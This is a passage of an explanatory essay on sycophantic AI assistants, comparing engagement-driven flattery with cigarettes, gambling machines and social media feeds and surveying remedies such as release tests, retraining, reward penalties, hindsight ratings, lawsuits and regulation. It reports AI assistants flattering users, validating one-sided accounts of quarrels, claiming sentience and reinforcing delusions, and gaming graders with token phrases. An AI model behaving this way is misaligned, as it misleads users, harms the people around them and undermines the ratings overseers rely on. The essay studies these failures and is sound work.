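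Another reply is that people cannot consent to flattery they mistake for a fair hearing. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If users think they are getting a neutral opinion, their choice is weak evidence of whether they want a flattering one. But this is a stronger argument for telling users about the flattery than for removing it. Someone who knows that an assistant is biased in their favour and still prefers it has made an informed choice. Researchers do not yet know how many people would choose this way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* leaves open whether warnings or greater transparency would change people's preferences.

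The strongest reply is that the user's consent doesn't cover harm to other people, such as a friend who never gets an apology. Two people may also consult the same assistant about the same quarrel. Naveed and Fain gave their chatbots 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. The ordinary version told both sides that they were not at fault in 25% of cases, and the strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%. The accuracy-first version still did so in 19%, perhaps partly because some quarrels are nobody's fault.

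This reply does not apply to users who harm only themselves, for example by neglecting their sleep. It also depends on other people being worse off, and the studies so far have questioned only the person who used the chatbot. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more. Some people are also wise not to apologise, such as someone leaving an abusive partner. And society accepts some one-sided help, such as a lawyer who argues for the client and leaves the other side to find its own lawyer. A company therefore has little reason to refuse validation to someone who knows the assistant is flattering them, is still glad of it a year later, and hurts nobody by using it.

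## Cigarettes, gambling machines and social media feeds

Tobacco companies used to defend smoking as something adults freely choose, which is also one of the better defences of a flattering chatbot, but they knew the defence had a weakness. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, an analysis of documents from the cigarette maker Philip Morris, quotes a memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group. The memo's writer called the claim that nicotine is addictive "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company can't defend an addicted smoker's habit as a free choice.

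Critics of engagement-optimised AI often compare it with cigarettes, gambling machines and social media feeds. Researchers have studied all three long enough to know a good deal about which features keep people using them, whether those features cause the harm, what happened when someone weakened them, and what the makers knew.

### Direct harm and prolonged exposure

A feature can harm people directly, as the tar in cigarette smoke does, or keep them exposed to something harmful, as nicotine does.

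In the earlier example of repeated conversations, a user's total gain or loss was *v*/(1 − *r*), where *v* is the value of each conversation and *r* is the chance of coming back for another. A directly harmful feature lowers *v*, while a feature that prolongs exposure raises *r*. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the total by 2.5, whether it is a gain or a loss. A user who loses 0.5 per conversation then loses 2.5 in total instead of 1, and a user who gains 2 per conversation gains 10 instead of 4.

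A question at the end of a reply, or a message that brings someone back to the app, is therefore only as bad as what it leads to. Flattery can both lower the value of a piece of advice and make the user want more of it.

### Cigarettes

Nicotine keeps most smokers smoking, but the smoke causes most of the disease. Greenhalgh, Winnall and Scollo (2019) note in *Reducing the nicotine content of cigarettes* that many smokers wrongly believe nicotine is one of the main causes. Young people also tend to think they will be able to stop whenever they like. In 2002, about 90% of smokers regretted having started, so most judged, on reflection, that they would have been better off without a product they bought every week.

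In 1963, the top lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that the firm was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Tobacco companies publicly denied throughout the 1980s that nicotine was addictive. In 1997, Philip Morris told a US Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions".

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Philip Morris also tried selling a cigarette with hardly any nicotine, as Mitch Zeller, a former head of tobacco regulation at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told CBS News. The cigarette, called Next, won less than 0.2% of the market, according to *Is low-nicotine Marlboro snus really snus?*. Another low-nicotine brand, Quest, also failed.

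These cigarettes may have failed for reasons besides their lack of nicotine. Removing nicotine can change the flavour, and smokers rated such cigarettes as less palatable as well as less satisfying. Smokers could also buy ordinary cigarettes from the same shelf.

Greenhalgh and colleagues report that, in clinical trials, smokers who switch to reduced-nicotine cigarettes tend to smoke fewer cigarettes a day, become less dependent and make more attempts to quit. Researchers had worried that people would puff harder to make up for the missing nicotine, but studies have consistently found little sign of this. The cigarettes are still dangerous, and they help because people smoke fewer of them. For the same reason, no company would want to be the only one selling them.

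A legal limit on nicotine would avoid this problem because it would apply to every brand. In January 2025, the FDA proposed a maximum of 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco. The average among the top 100 brands in 2017 was 17.2 milligrams per gram, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule* (2025), so the limit would cut that average by about 96%. The aim, according to the FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025), is to make the products it covers less addictive.

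*Reducing Nicotine in Cigarettes Will Reduce Addiction and Save Lives* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026) gives the FDA's estimates that a limit on nicotine in cigarettes would lead 19.5 million smokers to quit within five years and save 4.3 million lives by the end of the century. These figures come from models, since no country has ever imposed such a limit. New Zealand passed a law that included one and then repealed it.

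Cigarette makers argue that a limit of 0.70 milligrams amounts to reducing nicotine to zero, which US law forbids the FDA to do. One company, ITG Brands, also objects that the change would take at least eight to twelve years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* (2025). Some researchers worry about an illegal trade in stronger cigarettes, though others think the risk is small.

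The proposal now seems to have stalled, although official sources are inconsistent about its status. HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), the US health department's list of planned rules, marks it as withdrawn on 21 April 2025, but the FDA kept accepting public comments until September. In summer 2025, a former policy director at the FDA's tobacco centre wrote in the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?* that the government had not withdrawn it. The FDA still included the proposal in its own list of tobacco rules in mid-2026. No law or court order sets a deadline for finishing the rule, and the former official thought it could not go ahead without White House support.

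The health department also lists the agency's proposed ban on menthol cigarettes as withdrawn. The agency received 175,000 comments on the proposal in 2022, and 97% were form letters opposing it. Nearly half of these letters used the same language as campaigns run by the tobacco companies Altria or Reynolds American, according to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). Some of the people who sent them presumably did want to keep smoking menthols.

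Smoking declined anyway, from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to fewer than 12% in 2022. Health warnings, taxes, advertising restrictions, indoor smoking bans and lawsuits all helped. In a 1998 settlement, Philip Morris and three other companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. They covered much of the cost by raising cigarette prices, so the settlement worked rather like another tax. Together, these measures made cigarettes more expensive, less convenient and less respectable, but left in the nicotine that keeps people buying them.

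### Gambling machines

A slot machine decides each spin at random, with odds that favour the house. A player who makes 600 one-dollar bets in an hour on a machine that returns 90 cents on the dollar will lose $60 on average. A feature that keeps them playing for a second hour costs them another $60 on average, even if it doesn't change the odds. The direct harm here comes from the odds, and the feature prolongs the player's exposure to them.

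One such feature is the **near miss**, such as when two cherries line up and the third stops just above the line. It is a loss like any other, and on a random machine it doesn't help predict the next spin. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) had volunteers play a simplified slot machine and rate each result. Near misses felt worse than ordinary losses but made people keener to continue, though only when they had chosen the winning symbol themselves, which may have given them a sense of control.

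The evidence that near misses make people play slot machines for longer, and not just want to, is weaker than their reputation suggests. *Effects of the "Near Miss" and the "Big Win" on Persistence at Slot Machine Gambling* (Kassinove and Schare, 2001) found that students played longest when 30% of spins were near misses, and for less time when the share was 15% or 45%. But *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2020) reviewed half a century of research, reported new experiments with people and pigeons, and found little support for the idea that near misses prolong play.

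There is better evidence that machines mislead players about whether they are winning. Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. A player might stake 1 cent on each of 20 lines and win 5 cents on one of them. The machine flashes and plays a tune, though the player has lost 15 cents. Researchers call this a **loss disguised as a win**.

*Losses Disguised as Wins in Modern Multi-Line Video Slot Machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) measured how much novice players sweated after each spin, a common test of arousal. The players reacted to disguised losses much as they did to real wins, and more strongly than to ordinary losses. *Using Sound to Unmask Losses Disguised as Wins in Multiline Slot Machines* (Dixon and colleagues, 2015) tested the effect of changing the sound. Players overestimated how often they had won when disguised losses came with a celebratory tune.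 With a negative sound, they recognised these spins as losses and estimated their wins much more accurately. Neither experiment measured how much more money people lose because of the tunes.

Manufacturers have long known that the display matters. In the late 1980s, the Japanese company Universal sold machines in Nevada whose software, after determining that a player had lost, arranged the symbols to look like a near miss. The state's regulators stopped this in 1989 but continued to allow another technique that makes near misses appear more often than the visible reels would produce by chance. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing designers and gamblers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). She describes an industry that aims to maximise "time on device", a measure familiar to app developers.

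Gambling machines get much of their revenue from the heaviest players. The best-known estimate is from the Australian government's Productivity Commission, whose report *Gambling* (2010) attributed about 40% of spending on the machines to problem gamblers, who made up less than 1% of adults. The plausible range was 22% to 60%, because people report their gambling spending inaccurately. If the central estimate is right, protecting these players well enough to halve their spending would cut machine revenue by a fifth.

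Governments have therefore made most of the changes. Since 2021, Britain has banned online slot games from celebrating a return that is no larger than the stake. Norway went much further, removing all its slot machines in 2007 and later replacing them with fewer, state-run machines with compulsory spending limits. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers when EGMs are Banned* (Lund, 2009) found that people gambled less and had fewer problems after the removal, with little sign that they had moved to other games. But Norway removed the whole product, so this does not show how much any one feature contributed to the problems.

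### Social media feeds

A feed may have thousands of posts to show a user, and platforms' algorithms usually rank them by how likely the user is to click, reply or share. This ranking can both prolong use and affect what the user sees, so the two kinds of harm are harder to separate than they are with nicotine.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In early 2023, several hundred users answered questions about posts from their normal feed and about the most recent posts from accounts they followed. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. The political posts picked by the algorithm were also more likely to attack the other side, and they left readers with a worse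 opinion of it.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choice of political posts. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what each user said they wanted to see, the selected posts were less angry, but the ranking may also have left out more posts from the other political side.

Facebook faced the same conflict in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments that the company called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to judge widely seen posts as bad. Its engineers then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and moved these posts down the feed.

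The first version reduced objectionable content, but it also reduced how often people opened Facebook, a figure that executives watched closely. An internal summary described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a milder version, which demoted more posts but demoted them less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

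This is unusually direct evidence of the conflict, because one company measured both how users judged posts and how much they used the site, then changed course when use fell. The evidence is limited, though, because a post that is bad for the world may not be bad for the person reading it, and the size of the drop is not public. Facebook also disputed the story's wider claims. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had spoken to the reporters had no say in the decisions.

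Several days after the US presidential election that November, Facebook also began showing reliable news publishers more prominently. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive who oversaw such work, said the company had always meant it to be temporary.

Facebook has sometimes accepted lower use. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, and argued that this would strengthen the business in the long run. According to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*, the company later gave comments and shares less weight in its ranking after finding that doing so reduced bad experiences such as bullying.

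Weakening a feature may also do less good than critics expect. During the 2020 election, Meta let academics remove reshared posts from some users' feeds. These users saw less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. But their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months, and they knew less about the news.

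#### How much use people regret

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated how much of people's social media use is due to a lack of self-control. They studied about 2,000 American adults, who spent an average of 153 minutes a day on their phones using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that part of their use had been habit. Other participants got a tool for setting daily time limits but were not paid to use it. They used the apps 22 minutes a day less, or about 16%. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such a tool, so its popularity suggests that many people wanted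 protection from their own impulses.

The researchers put these results into an economic model that, like the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, distinguishes what people plan from what they do when tempted. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or about 48 minutes a day. That is larger than the 22-minute effect of the time limits because the model allows for people underestimating their problem and setting limits that are too loose. The 48 minutes depends on the model's assumptions, while the 22 minutes was measured in the experiment, but by either figure most of the use was deliberate.

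Spending more time than planned may still do people little harm. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and other colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants became slightly happier, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and less well informed about the news.

#### Products that people would pay to see disappear

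In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found another way heavy use can be misleading. They asked more than 1,000 American students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They also asked how much the students would value having other students give up the app too.

| Average value to students | TikTok | Instagram |
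|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

Many students used the apps because everyone else did and they didn't want to be left out, so a company that looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that they loved the apps. After accounting for this, the researchers found that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the app existed. These students might have had excellent self-control, since each was making a sensible choice given what the others were doing. Better reminders or time limits would therefore not have helped them.

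### The 2026 trials over addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

Her lawyers focused on design features such as endless scrolling and notifications. US law largely protects platforms from claims over what their users post, so the case had to rest on how the companies kept her looking at the posts. This argument is close to the distinction between direct harm and prolonged exposure, and the jury accepted that a company can be responsible for prolonged exposure.

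The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies then appealed in July, Meta first (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026) and YouTube a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A higher court could still reverse the verdict.

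Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about child exploitation and misleading safety claims, and less about compulsive use. Meta said it would appeal.

A jury's verdict on one person's life is weak scientific evidence. Meta argued that the young woman's difficulties had other causes, and nobody can know how she would have fared without the apps. The $6 million award was also small, since Meta alone took in about $200 billion in 2025, or $6 million roughly every 16 minutes. The verdict matters more as a guide to what thousands of similar claims might cost. The tobacco companies had won almost every case for years before they agreed to the 1998 settlement.

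### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Product | What prolongs use | What does the harm | What happened when someone weakened the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Nicotine | Mostly smoke | Next won under 0.2% of the market |
| Gambling machines | Misleading displays and fast play | Losing bets | Players judged their losses more accurately |
| Social media feeds | Ranking by engagement | Some posts, lost time and pressure to join in | Facebook's users visited less often |
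| AI assistants | Agreement, warmth and memory, among others | Some replies, and lost time with people | Users protested until OpenAI brought GPT-4o back |

The closest resemblance is that a company acting alone risks losing customers. Philip Morris could sell a less addictive cigarette, but smokers bought other brands. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model and had to restore the old one within days. Facebook, however, found a milder change that did some good without measurably reducing visits. An AI company could probably make its model less agreeable by a similarly small amount without losing many users, since their liking for agreement seems to level off near its peak.

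Flattering advice is also rather like a loss disguised as a win. A gambler who hears a tune thinks the spin made money, and a user who is told they handled a quarrel well thinks they got good advice. Neither can correct the mistake from experience, because the experience is what misled them. The problem is easier to fix in a slot machine. Its software records exactly how much the player staked and won, so the manufacturer can make it play a different sound after a loss. An assistant has only the user's account of the quarrel and often can't tell whether the user was in the right.

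The largest difference between an assistant and a cigarette is that an assistant can be very useful. Few people would doubt that Americans would be better off smoking half as much. If they used ChatGPT half as much, some would avoid bad advice, but others would lose help with their work or an explanation of their lab results. Time spent with an assistant is therefore a poor measure of harm, and a general limit on use would reduce helpful uses along with harmful ones. Gambling and social media fall somewhere in between, since both give many people some pleasure and feeds also keep them in touch and informed.

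AI companies can also change their product more easily than tobacco companies can. Burning tobacco always makes smoke, but a developer can retrain a model to respond differently. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut sycophancy sharply between one model and the next, which weakens any claim that a company has no choice. But a company can make its assistant more flattering just as quickly, perhaps without intending to, as OpenAI did in April 2025. A laboratory that measures the nicotine in one pack of cigarettes can expect the next pack to be the same, but an assistant tested in March may have changed by May.

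The harm also depends on what the assistant says and to whom. One cigarette does about as much damage as another, so a regulator can set a limit in milligrams. "You did nothing wrong" may be what a person leaving an abusive partner needs to hear, but it would mislead someone who kept a friend waiting out of spite. A single limit on agreement could not be right for both, so a company or regulator has to judge whether the agreement was warranted in each case.

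Flat AI subscriptions also create different incentives from gaming machines. Gaming machines earn a large share of their revenue from people whose gambling harms them, while the heaviest users on a flat subscription mostly add to an AI company's costs. Advertising, or charging companion chatbot users by the message, would bring the incentives closer to those of a social media feed.

Finally, most people who use an AI assistant would do so even if their friends didn't. A student who leaves Instagram may miss parties, but they can stop asking ChatGPT about their love life without losing touch with anyone. The trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found should therefore be weaker when people use AI for personal advice, though it may be strong at work or university, where people who would rather not use AI have to compete with those who do.

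## Ways to make harm count in product decisions

No single limit on agreement would suit every conversation, so a company that wants to reduce harmful flattery has to look for it in particular kinds of conversation and use what it finds when deciding how to train its models and which to release. Lawsuits and regulation can give it more reason to do so.

### Tests that can block a release

To test a model for sycophancy, a company gives it a fixed set of conversations that invite unwarranted agreement. Another model grades the replies, and the company compares the failure rate with that of the version already in use. The test matters only if managers will hold back a model that fails it, even one that users like.

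OpenAI promised such tests after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. It also said it might let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers know they have a new version, so they may report flattery that someone in an A/B test would take for sincere praise. But they are probably not the users most easily swayed by flattery.

When GPT-5 came out that August, its main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's system card. This 64% fall is close to the 69 to 75% fall OpenAI measured in live conversations, so the fixed test seems to be a fair guide to real use. Users then protested until OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, although they objected to more than the loss of flattery.

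In October 2025, OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It also updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65 to 80% fewer inadequate replies in sensitive conversations. OpenAI released the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, even though it did slightly worse than the updated model on mental health and emotional reliance, as OpenAI acknowledged in the system card. GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version.

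A slight decline may be acceptable if the model improves in other ways, or it may be noise. If two equally good versions each fail about 9% of 1,000 test conversations, the difference between their measured failure rates has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. But small declines can add up. Five releases that each raise the failure rate by 5% together raise it by 28%. A company could prevent this by comparing each candidate with the best earlier version instead of the latest one.

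OpenAI was still testing for emotional reliance in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model did better than its predecessor with users under 18. The test uses unusually difficult conversations, so its scores do not measure how often the problem arises for ordinary users.

### Retraining Claude on relationship advice

Anthropic has described in more detail how it went from measuring sycophancy to training against it. Its researchers examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they accounted for the most sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total, though they made up only 12% of requests for guidance.

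Anthropic's researchers found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on other subjects. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%). But if those two rates applied to every subject, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy in relationship conversations by only about half a percentage point, so it explains little of the difference between subjects. Anthropic's other explanation, that Claude hears only one side of the story, may matter more.

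To retrain Claude, Anthropic invented relationship dilemmas in which users criticised the model's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave.

The researchers then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. They gave each new model the first part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies itself. This makes the test harder, because a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. An older model changed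 its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had described.

Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, since much else changed between the two versions. The test may also overstate the improvement, because it consists of conversations that older models handled badly, and the new models may have different weaknesses. The study doesn't report whether users liked the franker advice or came back less often.

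Training may not discourage flattery even when an AI grades replies against written principles. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), three models chose between texts under the guidance of Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then worked out how much weight each of a list of good and bad traits had in those choices. Sycophancy had a positive weight for all three models, so training on their choices would have rewarded it.

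Their remedy is to forbid a positive weight on any trait listed as bad. The weight on sycophancy will then usually be zero, so training will not reward flattery, but it will not penalise it either. The remedy also works only for faults that someone thought to list.

### Instructions not to simply agree

A company can change a model's instructions much faster than it can retrain the model, so OpenAI used new instructions as a stopgap during the GPT-4o rollback.

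An accuracy-first instruction may reduce approval more than use. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the instruction made users less satisfied but did not measurably change how many messages they sent. Such an instruction also doesn't change the model's training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a model trained for approval will keep tending to act against such instructions, and that later updates may gradually weaken their effect.

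### Changing what training rewards

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of replies that agree with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest change that prevents training from making such agreement more common. In the simple case where agreeing replies always score 0.2 points more than corrections, a penalty of 0.2 removes the advantage. An assistant that agreed half the time before strong training would still agree half the time afterwards, instead of 88% of the time. The penalty does not reduce any sycophancy the model already had. To apply it, the company must also be able to tell which beliefs are false, which is feasible for a claim about the colour of the sun but much harder for a user's account of a marriage.

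Sycophancy is also only part of the problem, because an assistant can take over a user's decision without flattering them, for example by telling them to leave their partner before asking what they want from the relationship. Sharma and colleagues therefore suggest a separate reward for protecting the user's own judgement. A reply would score well if it helped the user work out what mattered to them, and badly if it only told them what to do.

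An ideal preference model, unlike the ordinary one tested, would pick a reply that leaves the decision to the user whenever one of the candidates does. It could help a great deal without teaching the assistant anything new. If half of an assistant's replies to a question take over the decision, the chance that four candidates all do so is only about 6%, so the ideal model would nearly always find a better one.

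Building such a reward is difficult. The model that graded replies for Sharma's team sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on those grades could learn to add the phrase and still make people's decisions for them, much as Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye. Some users also have good reason to want a direct answer. Sharma and colleagues add that when someone is in acute danger, getting them to safety matters more than preserving their independence.

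### Ratings given in hindsight

A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution will be pleased when a chatbot says one in the shop has it. If that is false, the shopper finds out only after giving the chatbot a good rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on later ratings would give more honest advice.

1. A language model played a shopper with a particular need. The chatbot could see every product's details and answered the shopper's questions.
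2. The simulated shopper decided what to buy, if anything.
3. For one version of the chatbot, the shopper compared two conversations straight away. For the other, the shopper first learned whether the product met the need.
4. The researchers trained each version towards the conversations its shoppers preferred.

The real benefit to a simulated shopper was scored as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, the shoppers became more satisfied while the real benefit to them fell below zero.

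The researchers then had 200 people use one of the two finished chatbots.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The difference in first ratings is well within what chance could produce, so the honest chatbot lost almost no approval. But a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose it.

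Hindsight helps because a false promise from a chatbot can raise a shopper's expectations but can't change the product they receive. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating. They argue that this holds even when the simulation is wrong, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

The models tested were small and are now old. Simulating how a friend will react to an angry message is also harder than checking a television's resolution, particularly from one side's account of the quarrel. The benefits carried over only slightly to a separate sycophancy test, where the sycophancy rate was 66.7% after hindsight training and 70.0% after ordinary training.

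### Asking real users again later

A company could avoid simulation by contacting users after they have acted. Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and judge by its long-term effects. Users who chose this mode could agree to answer questions days or weeks later about any regrets or progress towards their goals. They could also choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them like a coach.

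Many users won't reply to the survey, and those harmed by the advice may be the least likely to. Suppose one version of an assistant harms 100 of every 1,000 people who ask for advice, and another harms 200. If a tenth of the harmed users and a fifth of the others reply, the measured harm rates would be 5% and 11%, about half the true rates of 10% and 20%. As long as users of both versions reply at the same rates, the survey would still correctly rank the first version as safer, so a company can choose between them without knowing exactly how much harm each one does.

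A more serious problem is that some users never discover that the advice was bad. Anthropic found that Claude users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, and they would probably give the same answer in a later survey that asked only whether they were satisfied.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out how its advice turned out. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the right answer after each question soon adjusted how much they relied on a model's advice. Such feedback is rare outside experiments, and for money, diet or careers it may come too late. A follow-up survey should therefore ask about events as well as opinions. Someone convinced that their family is plotting against them will not report regret, but may truthfully say that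 they have stopped sleeping, lost money or broken off contact with a sister.

These questions are intrusive. Anderson and colleagues answer that taking part should be voluntary and that companies should collect as little data as possible. Voluntary surveys are biased, but companies already judge their assistants by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a small minority of users.

### What longer tests can correct

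An A/B test that runs for months can lead a company to reverse a decision, even if it measures only use and revenue. Google found this with ads in its search results. Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them. If a page carries four ads instead of two and users become half as likely to click on each, Google gains nothing and users get a worse page.

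Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explained how to measure this learning in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). They showed groups of users different ads over a long period, then gave every group the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. Google used the results to predict long-term effects from short-term figures, and halved the number of ads in its mobile search results.

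In 2022, Facebook's analytics team described a similar result from an experiment in which the company sent some users far fewer notifications. These users opened the app less at first, but over about a year the loss turned into a gain. A test of a few weeks would have led Facebook to keep sending the extra notifications.

In both cases, the company eventually saw the harm in its own figures because users reacted to what annoyed them. The invented example below has three groups of 1,000 users, two of which get a flattering assistant.

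| Assistant and users' reaction | Daily users after two weeks | Daily users after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 500 | 500 |
| Flattering, and users tire of it | 525 | 470 |
| Flattering, and users go on trusting it | 525 | 525 |

A company that runs a two-week test will choose the flattering assistant whether or not users would eventually tire of the flattery. A year-long test corrects the mistake if they do tire of it, but if they keep trusting it, the longer test only makes the company more confident in the wrong choice.

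Some people keep using a chatbot that is harming them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which chatbots and users had built on delusional beliefs together. Some users had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. Such messages may be more common among people who were already deeply involved, but either way the company's logs would record these users as highly engaged.

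Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this among Character.AI's heavy users, who tended to still be heavy users a year later even though continued use was associated with lower well-being. Heavy use at the start was not by itself significantly associated with later well-being.

Long tests are also awkward for a product that changes every few months, because the company may replace a model before the results arrive. The company could instead keep a small group of users on a less agreeable setting through several updates and compare them with everyone else. It would still have to ask both groups how they were doing to catch harm to users who stay with the product.

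### Lawsuits over defective design

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent, through features such as memory, a human-like manner and constant validation. They also alleged that it had rushed safety testing to release the model before a competitor's. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

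The parents mainly argue that ChatGPT is a product with a **design defect**. In California, a product can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the design was worth the risk. The court can consider whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. Evidence that a company tested a less sycophantic version and rejected it because people used it less could therefore be very damaging to its defence.

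An earlier case showed that this theory could survive a first challenge. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. The company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let Garcia pursue claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI later stopped open-ended chats for users under 18. In January 2026, the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement left undecided whether the design was defective.

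Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted five wrongful death suits against OpenAI in November 2025, and more followed that winter. The March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media rested on a similar argument about design, which makes such suits more threatening.

Lawsuits can change the incentive itself, because they make companies pay for harm that usage figures leave out. A company that had to pay $10 million in each of 100 cases would owe $1 billion, equal to a year of ChatGPT's advertising revenue at the rate OpenAI reported in 2026. But lawsuits mainly cover deaths and other severe injuries, and even then a family has to prove that the chatbot contributed. Someone who loses a friend because of a chatbot's flattery can't realistically sue. A company might therefore improve how its assistant handles suicidal users but leave everyday flattery alone.

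### What regulators require

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if users might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

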